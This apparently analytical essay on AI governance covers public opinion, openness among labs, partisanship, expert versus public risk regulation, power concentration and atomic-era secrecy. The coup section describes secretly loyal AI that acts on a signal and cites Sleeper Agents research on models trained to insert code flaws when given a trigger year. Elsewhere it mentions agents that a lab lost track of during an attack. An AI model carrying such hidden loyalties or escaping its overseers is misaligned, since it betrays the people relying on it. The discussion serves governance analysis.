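Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, and neither is public pressure. He says that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. Other evidence fits his account. His essay came out weeks before the midterms, so the results cannot have prompted it. Pachocki links to the essay in his own proposal, which he presents as a step towards shared safety measures, so at least part of the change was one lab responding to another.

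Pew's series is also evidence against public concern as the main cause. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 52% in 2023, when campaigners called for a six-month pause and the leading labs carried on. It was 52% again in June 2026, shortly before some of the same labs began to propose limits. Developers acted differently at the same level of concern, so that concern alone was not enough to make them slow down. Faster progress and a serious incident more plausibly explain the timing.

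Public concern may still have made the proposals politically possible. A chief executive who asks for speed limits needs legislators to pass them, and legislators risk less when majorities in both parties already think AI is moving too fast. Developers may also have expected harsher rules if they offered nothing, though few would say so publicly. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that pacing would allow time for public debate.

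The case that the public influenced OpenAI is somewhat stronger than the case that it influenced Amodei's first essay. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman made their proposals within four weeks of an election in which the network that Brockman helped to fund had lost its largest competitive race and candidates had campaigned against data centres. They may have been responding to voters, to Anthropic or to their own models, and any of the three would have led them to publish much the same thing. Internal records from the autumn could show which mattered most, but none is public.

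## How publicity can speed up development or misdirect the response

Someone who becomes convinced that AI could end in disaster may campaign to restrain it, or may decide that a careful person ought to build it first. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the second course, so making more people worry about AI can also lead some of them to build it. Publicity carries other risks too. Announcements can show rivals what to build, a widely discussed issue can split along party lines, and a frightened public can demand protection from the wrong threat.

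### How worried people founded AI labs

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview. He guessed the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". TIME reports that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted.

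People who worried about AI also supplied contacts and money. Legg had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, through its 2010 conference. Thiel became an early backer of DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, invested later and came to own about 1% of the company.

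OpenAI began largely as a reaction to DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles messages that came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

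OpenAI's founders used publicity to compete for staff. Musk wanted the launch announcement to appeal more to the general public and to promise $1 billion in funding, and he wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counteroffers, so he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

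*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a forum essay, argues that this made matters worse because a credible competitor close behind DeepMind made it more dangerous than it would have been alone. OpenAI also soon needed far more money than its donors would give. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and in 2019 they created a for-profit arm. Musk had left by then, and in 2023 he started xAI, another competitor.

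Anthropic repeated the pattern. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021 because they expected larger models to keep getting more capable and wanted to focus more on making them safe. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of the best-known people warning about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he knew first-hand how OpenAI began.

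AI might not be far behind where it is today even if nobody had worried about it. Academics in Toronto produced the 2012 breakthrough that made neural networks fashionable, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google and Facebook had plenty of money and would have continued. But OpenAI bet on ever larger language models earlier than its bigger rivals did, and the success of ChatGPT pushed Google to rush out its own chatbot. The worried founders probably brought today's systems forward by a few years and almost certainly made the race closer. Their defenders reply that companies less interested in safety would otherwise have led the field, which is plausible but impossible to check.

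The founders and their backers were also a few wealthy or technically gifted people who mostly learned about the danger from books, conferences and one another. An ordinary voter who becomes alarmed about AI can't start a lab. The history is therefore a stronger argument against quietly persuading powerful people, the safety movement's original approach, than against informing the public. Publicity probably also speeds up development less now that every large investor has heard of AGI. In 2010 building it was an eccentric ambition, and a few rich converts mattered a great deal.

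Governments may be the exception. In his 2011 interview, Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low but called it a "double edged sword" because companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. A state that came to see AI as decisive for its security could still add far more money and secrecy than any billionaire worried about the risk.

### "Start being less open"

OpenAI's founders first hoped to make AI safer by giving it to everyone. Altman argued at the launch that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Six days later, Scott Alexander argued against this plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

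Alexander imagines a group of elites in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T car parts, although a small mistake in building it would destroy a hemisphere. They send the instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

In the AI version, a researcher called Dr. Good will test a system for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, and another, Dr. Amoral, wants only to finish first. If they start even, Dr. Amoral wins because he skips the testing. The hope was that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to test carefully. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on before the testing is finished, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the system runs.

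Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from roughly animal intelligence to far beyond human intelligence within weeks or months.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's main rival, DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". Earlier releases of the email hid the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) identifies him. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders and answered "Yup" to the reply from Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research. Sutskever had written that as they got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was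 fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

Eight years later, when Musk was suing the company for abandoning its mission, OpenAI (2024) published the exchange as evidence that he had understood the plan all along. The quotation in the body of its post stops just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI had not completely hidden its reservations about openness. In March 2016, its co-founder Greg Brockman drafted a reply to *Wired* admitting that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But many people who admired or joined OpenAI for its openness could not have known that its leaders already expected it to become less open.

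Progress since then has been less abrupt than Alexander feared. His example of a hard takeoff was an AI that was as smart as a cow in January and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by February. Models have instead improved over a decade, in public view. Alexander also gives little weight to hardware. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to how much computing the first human-level AI would require. Frontier training now costs so much that Dr. Amoral couldn't do it at home, even with full instructions. He could run a finished model much more cheaply, so Alexander's argument is stronger against releasing the weights of a dangerous system than against describing what such a system can do.

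### Which disclosures help rivals

Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI* that the safety community was divided over openness. The most careful analysis is Bostrom's (2017) *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which treats openness as several separate choices.

Publishing algorithms and code plausibly speeds up AI development, but Bostrom considers this a fairly weak effect. He worries more that it shrinks the leader's lead. Suppose developers can build some essential safety mechanism only after the rest of an AI works, and building it takes six months. A lab with a year's lead can take that time and stay ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front and a lab that waits may be overtaken. A lead also lets a lab accept a safe system that performs badly. If safe AI ran a hundred times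 slower than unsafe AI, a lab with a rival just behind it could hardly use it without being overtaken.

Openness also lets outsiders help make AI safer, but they can help make it more powerful too. Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might benefit more. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety and need an outside view of it more. Outsiders are also less likely to profit from faster development. But researchers already share much of their safety work, so a general increase in openness could speed up other AI research more than safety research.

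He doubts Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Labs that copy the same code may copy the same flaw. Even a balance of power among AIs might not protect people, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect other human species.

| What a developer discloses | Effect on the race | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Plausibly faster progress and a smaller lead for the front-runner | Outsiders can work on the system, but the leader has less room to pause |
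| Capabilities and forecasts | May intensify racing | Society can prepare, and governments can see when to step in |
| Safety techniques | Little, if they reveal nothing else | Clearly good |
| Goals, plans and governance | May reduce the pressure to cut corners | Builds trust and lets outsiders object |

The second row is the difficult one, since the 2013 race model also found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can raise the risk.

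Work that a lab publishes long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread anyway, so early openness does little harm. A lab could start open and close later, as Sutskever proposed. But Bostrom points out that a lab that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals against secret AGI training roughly follow this division, since they would reveal capabilities and safety arguments but keep code and weights private. One reader asked him whether they would still speed up rival American companies, which probably can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal test results could show a competitor which line of research works and help it raise money. Wider access to models could also allow distillation,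 where a developer trains its own model on another's answers. A second reader replied that investors and people in the industry already more or less know what is going on. Outsiders lack a credible source, so they can dismiss the same news as hype. This reader's main question was whether a lab would really spend more on safety if its American rivals were further behind.

A case from 2024 suggests that the first reader was partly right. In September, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and published charts of its performance without fully explaining the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model two months later and released the weights of a finished one in January 2025. DeepSeek may well have been working on the idea already, but every competitor could see from OpenAI's charts that it was worth the money. The public also learned from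 them of a real jump in ability. A disclosure rule could still give the public most of this information while helping competitors less, by requiring labs to report dangerous abilities and incidents but not the training methods that produced them.

### When an issue becomes partisan

Climate change is often cited as a warning of what can happen to a scientific issue once it becomes widely known. In 1997, Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were within a few percentage points of each other in saying that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 they were more than 30 points apart, even though the scientific evidence had become stronger. The gap on that question widened mainly because Democrats became more concerned, but Republicans also became much more likely to say that the news exaggerated the problem. Deborah Guber traced this split in *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013).

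In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Seth Herd drew on Guber's work to warn that views about AI could also split along party lines. He blamed motivated reasoning combined with social rewards. People get on better with those around them if they share their important beliefs, so arguments for those beliefs come to mind more easily. He doubted that contrary evidence usually hardens people's views, which leaves room for persuasion. But he thought campaigners could ruin their chances by sounding certain or treating their audience as stupid. In 2023 most people's views about AI risk were still weak and didn't follow party lines.

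Views on AI mostly still don't divide along party lines. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, the parties hardly differed on keeping AI under human control. They differed more on speed: 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 64% of all adults. If Republicans made up 30% to 40% of the sample, the figure for everyone else was about 70%. That gap of around 15 points is about half the size of the climate gap in 2008, and majorities of both Republicans and everyone else thought AI was developing too quickly.

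Statements by politicians and prominent people are less reassuring, because voters often take their opinions from leaders they trust. Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, while several Democrats won governorships after taking hard lines on data centres. Gizmodo reports that Thiel, in a private lecture, described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once helped to fund. Thiel's remarks alone won't change many votes, but if enough conservatives come to see AI safety as part of environmentalism, it could divide voters by party as climate change has.

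Staying quiet about advanced AI would no longer keep it from becoming one party's cause, because AI is already an election issue. Having advocates in both parties would help more. In September 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal evaluation of advanced AI, which made it harder for voters to see the subject as partisan.

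### Experts, the public and the wrong target

Even when the public agrees across party lines, it may worry about the wrong thing. Legal scholars and psychologists have argued for decades about how much weight a government should give such worries.

Stephen Breyer made the case for experts in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), a year before he joined the US Supreme Court. He described a lawsuit he had heard as a judge over a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. After most of the clean-up, one company was still fighting over the $9.3 million cost of burning the remaining soil. Burning it would raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat a little of the dirt from 70 to 245, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer thought such wasteful spending came from a circle in which public alarm, hasty laws and uncertain science reinforced one another. He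 proposed a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, who could move money from minor risks to serious ones.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained how public alarm can grow. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example and partly by how worried others seem. Each person who repeats a frightening story makes it easier to recall, and those who doubt it keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people picturing a terrible outcome tend to ignore how unlikely it is. He wanted governments to respond to the public's values but not to its factual mistakes, and to use cost-benefit analysis to tell them apart.

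In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople also considered whether a risk was involuntary, unfamiliar, catastrophic or unfair to later generations, and Slovic argued that these concerns are reasonable. He also thought that a small accident can be important as a signal. If it reveals that nobody fully understands a technology, people may rightly react more strongly than the number of deaths would suggest.

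In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book, Dan Kahan, Slovic and others went further. People's beliefs about risk tend to follow their values. Those who prize free enterprise, for example, are slower to see industry as dangerous. The reviewers argued that experts are subject to this tendency too, so a government that dismisses public fears as errors may be settling a dispute about values while claiming only to correct the facts. Sunstein replied that culture does shape what people fear, but they can still be wrong about how dangerous something is.

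Breyer's complaint fits part of the public response to AI well. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 did nothing to control the models that worried the labs' own staff. But residents who wanted lower electricity bills or a quieter town weren't mistaken, because they got what they asked for.

His solution is harder to apply to AI. Chemical regulators can use animal tests and cancer statistics, although these are often uncertain too. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI, and leading researchers give very different estimates of its likelihood. When experts can't calculate the risk, Slovic's signals matter more. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a leading lab could lose track of its own agents for days, even though the attack would rank very low in a count of casualties.

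Breyer also wanted civil servants with no stake in the outcome to make the decisions. His argument supports a well-staffed public agency much more than it supports concentrated development, in which the people who judge the risk work for the companies that profit from taking it. Public pressure may be necessary to create a public agency like this, even if the agency then needs some protection from that pressure.

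### From private research to public campaign

MIRI has tried both secrecy and publicity. In 2018 it announced that it would keep its research private by default and release a result only if it decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. One main reason was that an insight into how to make AI understandable might also help people make it more powerful. The other was that researchers who had to worry about this with every idea might avoid their best ones, and privacy would let them think freely.

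MIRI's secrecy may have prevented some harm, but the research didn't succeed. MIRI said in 2020 that its main new line of work had made less progress than it had hoped and that it was changing course. The secrecy also hadn't kept anyone else from advancing, because the labs were independently developing more capable systems by training larger models.

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI then appointed new leaders and made policy and communications a higher priority than research. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so governments would have to stop the development of ever more general AI. The public and policymakers had also been more willing to listen than MIRI expected. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president,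 Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

The two policies can be reconciled. MIRI kept technical ideas private because they might help someone build AI, whereas it now publicises a danger and a political demand, which are of very little help to a builder. Bostrom draws a similar distinction between openness about science and openness about risks. MIRI also had less to lose by speaking up. In 2010 publicity about AGI could create new competitors, but by 2023 the competitors already existed and had billions of dollars.

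Its blunt style still carries a risk. Herd cited Yudkowsky as an example of someone whose near-certainty of doom may follow from his assumptions but who will lose listeners before he can explain them. MIRI answers that softer warnings would mislead people about its beliefs and lead to measures too weak to help. Both may be right, since a message that persuades some people to demand a halt can convince others that the subject is absurd.

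## What a small group can do with its power

MIRI's campaign is about AI that nobody can control. AI that its developers can control would bring a different danger, because they could use it to take over a country. In the past, anyone who tried that needed many people to cooperate, but advanced AI could make most of them unnecessary.

### Seizing power without followers

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past them and voted to end it about two and a half hours later. Yoon needed other people to act on his orders, and one of the commanders, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not done so.

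*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. A leader might replace officials, engineers and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. People in those jobs can refuse an order, leak it or resign, but these systems would do none of those things. The change could happen openly and for ordinary reasons. An army might automate its drones to save lives, and its leader would then depend on fewer and fewer people. He wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

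Someone with access to the training process could also make an AI secretly loyal to them. Ministries and military units would buy it in good faith, and it would behave normally for years, then act for that person when they gave a signal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that developers can hide behaviour like this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A secretly loyal AI that helped build its successors might make them loyal to the same person.

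Even without hidden loyalties, a group could gain a great advantage by keeping the strongest models to itself. It could set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design while courts, legislators and rival companies had only weaker tools. If AI had sped up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could make the group's models far more capable than anyone else's.

The plotters could be company executives, generals or an elected president who dismantles the checks on his office one at a time. A plot would also raise the risk of losing control of AI altogether, because the plotters would have to give their systems a lot of power while removing the people most likely to notice if those systems misbehaved.

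Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Outside auditors would check the AI for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with training. Several independent bodies would have access to the most powerful capabilities. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commanded enough of it to seize power.

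The people who would have to adopt these safeguards are the ones they restrain, which is an obvious weakness. Executives and politicians have more reason to accept the safeguards now, because they don't yet know who will be ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to matter.

### How experts rank the danger

Nobody has seen an AI-enabled coup, so estimates of the risk depend on judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

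For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

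| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 on the present course | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive racing | 16.6% | 7% |

Centralisation of power ranked fourth of the 24 risks by average severity, but the top four were practically tied, scoring between 3.47 and 3.49 out of 5. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

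The experts also expected precautions to cut the chance of a catastrophe from racing by more than half, but the chance of one from centralised power by only about two fifths. The comparison is loose because different experts rated different risks and the margins of error are wide. One expert wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means.

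The 18% covers any concentration of power and resources through AI, including growing inequality, so it is not the chance of a coup. A large enough financial loss would also count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The ranking is better evidence than the percentages, and in it AI risk specialists put the concentration of power in the same group as weapons and loss of control.

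### One project or several companies

Some people would deal with reckless or power-hungry labs by merging them. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually prompts the same demand for central control in the name of safety. The two disagree mainly about whether AI is more dangerous in the hands of a few company owners or a few government officials.

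Hadshar and Davidson compared a single Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end most of the racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. But regulation might reduce this racing anyway, and competition can also lead to the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes. In Gan's model, a sole developer chose a slow, safe pace, but it had no foreign competitor.

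Given competition with China, a merger could make AI safer or more dangerous. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be most valuable. But China might respond by merging its own labs, or even by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop.

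The effect on security is just as uncertain. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, and the project could use the government's best defences, but it would be a much more valuable target. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would be more useful against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill to break in and would have a stronger motive.

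They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing, and it wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several labs, which would have to share the president's attention. To limit that power, the government could let private companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could bar the project from political lobbying. But a later government could drop those rules, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

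| Issue | One project | Several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Little | More, unless regulation restrains it |
| Racing with China | Could ease or get worse | Continues |
| Theft of model weights | Harder, but thieves have more to gain | More targets, unless the government helps to protect them |
| Seizure of power | Fewer people able to expose or resist it | Rivals can expose it, unless one gets far ahead |
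| Public access to advanced AI | Depends on policy | Competition encourages it |

Hadshar and Davidson call the overall answer "very unclear", but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of a misaligned AI causing a disaster is below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field put it. Someone who thinks a disaster is much more likely could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one project. Both also helped write *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two papers are not independent evidence about power.

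They think a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other, and they suggest some ways to combine the two. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share them with companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could continue developing models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. The second option resembles the common rule in Gan's model.

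### What would restrain a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how to make a merger of US labs safer, without taking a position on whether they should merge. Any technician who saw signs of imminent danger could halt a training run, and increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it halted. The official who carried out the halt would have no contact with the model while on that duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A civilian board of technical experts would have legal authority over the main decisions. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it wider access, staff would have to present a safety case, which the board could approve only by a supermajority.

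There would also be internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk at each stage, and a channel for employees to object anonymously and get a decision. This would be an improvement on a lab where the chief executive can overrule the safety team.

However, nearly all of these measures would keep the project from building an unsafe AI, not from misusing a safe one. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from the paper's scope and limits the board to technical safety, so politicians would still decide how to use the AI. The board's independence is also uncertain. One model for it is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson years before his term was due to end.

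An international project to build AGI might be harder for one leader to capture, which could matter a great deal. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if AI improved quickly enough. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a project led by nine democracies and modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

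The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing its basic goals would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founding member's leadership could shut all of them down. If engineers could make it work, each founding member would also hold one part of the encrypted weights.

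These rules would put real limits on an American president, though a president who sent troops into the data centres on American soil might be able to disable the switches there. Involving more countries would also add bureaucracy and give spies more places to look, and the plan would still concentrate power more than regulated companies would. The United States would have to accept foreign vetoes over its most important technology, and its government would probably agree to that only if it became much more worried about AI than it is now.

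### The dangers of spreading power

Sharing powerful AI widely makes a coup harder because a coup depends on being stronger than everyone else. But sharing can also make terrorism easier, since each extra organisation with the same AI could use it to design a virus or lose it to someone who would. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the more actors are able to cause a harm, the more likely it is that at least one will.

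Sharing only some capabilities helps. Courts, legislators and rival companies could use the strongest models to check a government's claims or defend their own networks, while filters against biological weapons stayed on for everyone. This works less well for hacking, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skills as exploiting it.

An elected government can also be the small group that abuses its power, or at least tests its limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company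 a supply-chain risk, which restricted use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. A federal judge in San Francisco found one such designation unlawful in August 2026. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another, two to one.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how its army uses a lawful tool. Anthropic also had a point. The law may permit some kinds of surveillance only because nobody could carry them out on a large scale before AI. In a merged national project, no separate company could have objected. But Anthropic could withhold only its own models, so its refusal would not stop the Pentagon from buying similar ones elsewhere.

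The government can also decide who gets to use the best AI. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported that on 12 June officials told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the reasons but disabled both models for all customers. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that the government let some American companies use Mythos again two weeks later. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. This is poor evidence of abuse, because officials cited national security and reversed the order within three weeks. Still, a government that wanted exclusive access for worse reasons could use similar powers.

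Supporters of a public awakening hope voters would punish a leader who misused AI. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested a similar idea in *Democracy in America?* (2020) by asking Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of their party or preferred policies.

Fear can make people more willing to give a leader extra powers. After a wave of gang killings in El Salvador in 2022, President Nayib Bukele declared a state of emergency and made mass arrests. Murders fell sharply, and in 2024 he won re-election with about 85% of the vote, although the constitution had long barred consecutive terms. The following year his party abolished presidential term limits. After a serious AI accident, an informed and frightened public might also want somebody to take charge. An AI that refused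 only unlawful orders would be little help against a leader whose allies had already changed the law.

### Whether the people at risk should have a say

The Delphi experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for managing those risks to developers and governments. Few people object to a similar arrangement in aviation and medicine, where passengers choose to fly and patients can refuse treatment. But people can't opt out of a catastrophe that an AI lab causes, even if they have never used a chatbot.

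The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that people have a right not to be exposed to risks by others. Taken literally, this right would forbid driving, so he allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage. Most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from roads. The risk from frontier AI is harder to justify this way because a few companies impose it on everyone else, and those companies and their investors may receive much of the benefit.

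In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objects to rule by experts with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who is certain about an operation still needs the patient's consent. If the same is true of AI, the people at risk should have a say even when the developers know best. US elections would give very few of them that say, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 9%, and Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most people.

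The strongest reply is that people at risk have an even greater interest in a good decision. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right not to lose his freedom because jurors ignored the evidence, even if those jurors represent the public. Suppose that leaving AI to experts would cut the risk of human extinction from 10% to 1%. In a world of 8 billion people, giving the public control would then cause about 720 million more deaths on average. Many of the dead would be children or foreigners who had no vote, and most people would probably give up their own say to prevent those deaths.

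Nobody can show that the difference is so large while experts' estimates of the risk differ so widely. If someone could, the reply would be very hard to resist. Part of the decision also isn't technical. American nuclear regulators require designers to show that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets that limit, but they can't tell from their training whether the limit is acceptable to the people who live nearby.

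Hastings-Woodhouse would let the expert board set the equivalent limits for AI. Elected representatives could instead set the limits and leave the board to judge whether each model complied. This would give the public a say without asking voters to assess a safety case. Brennan's objection would still apply if the representatives chose a limit that was far too lax.

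## Technologies steered by small groups of experts

Small groups have set the limits for dangerous technologies before. American officials and physicists built the atomic bomb without telling the public or most of Congress. Molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments on DNA in 1974, then wrote the first rules for resuming them. The Soviet Union and the United States both developed biological weapons largely in secret, and a public controversy helped to end the American programme. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the internet and encryption, and found that none was a perfect model for governing AI. Still, the three cases above are good evidence of how small groups make mistakes and who corrects them.

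### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a splitting atom released particles that split more atoms, enough of the right material could explode with enormous force. He gave his patent to the British navy to keep it secret, and in 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

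In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that German chemists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep their work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart relates in *Scientists with a secret* that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to prepare for it.

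By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that splitting uranium released neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. Fermi still wanted to publish but agreed to accept the majority's view, and Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Bostrom and colleagues later recommended this kind of vote as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Szilard's circle then proposed that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but delay publication. A rival American group and two prominent British physicists agreed. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along.

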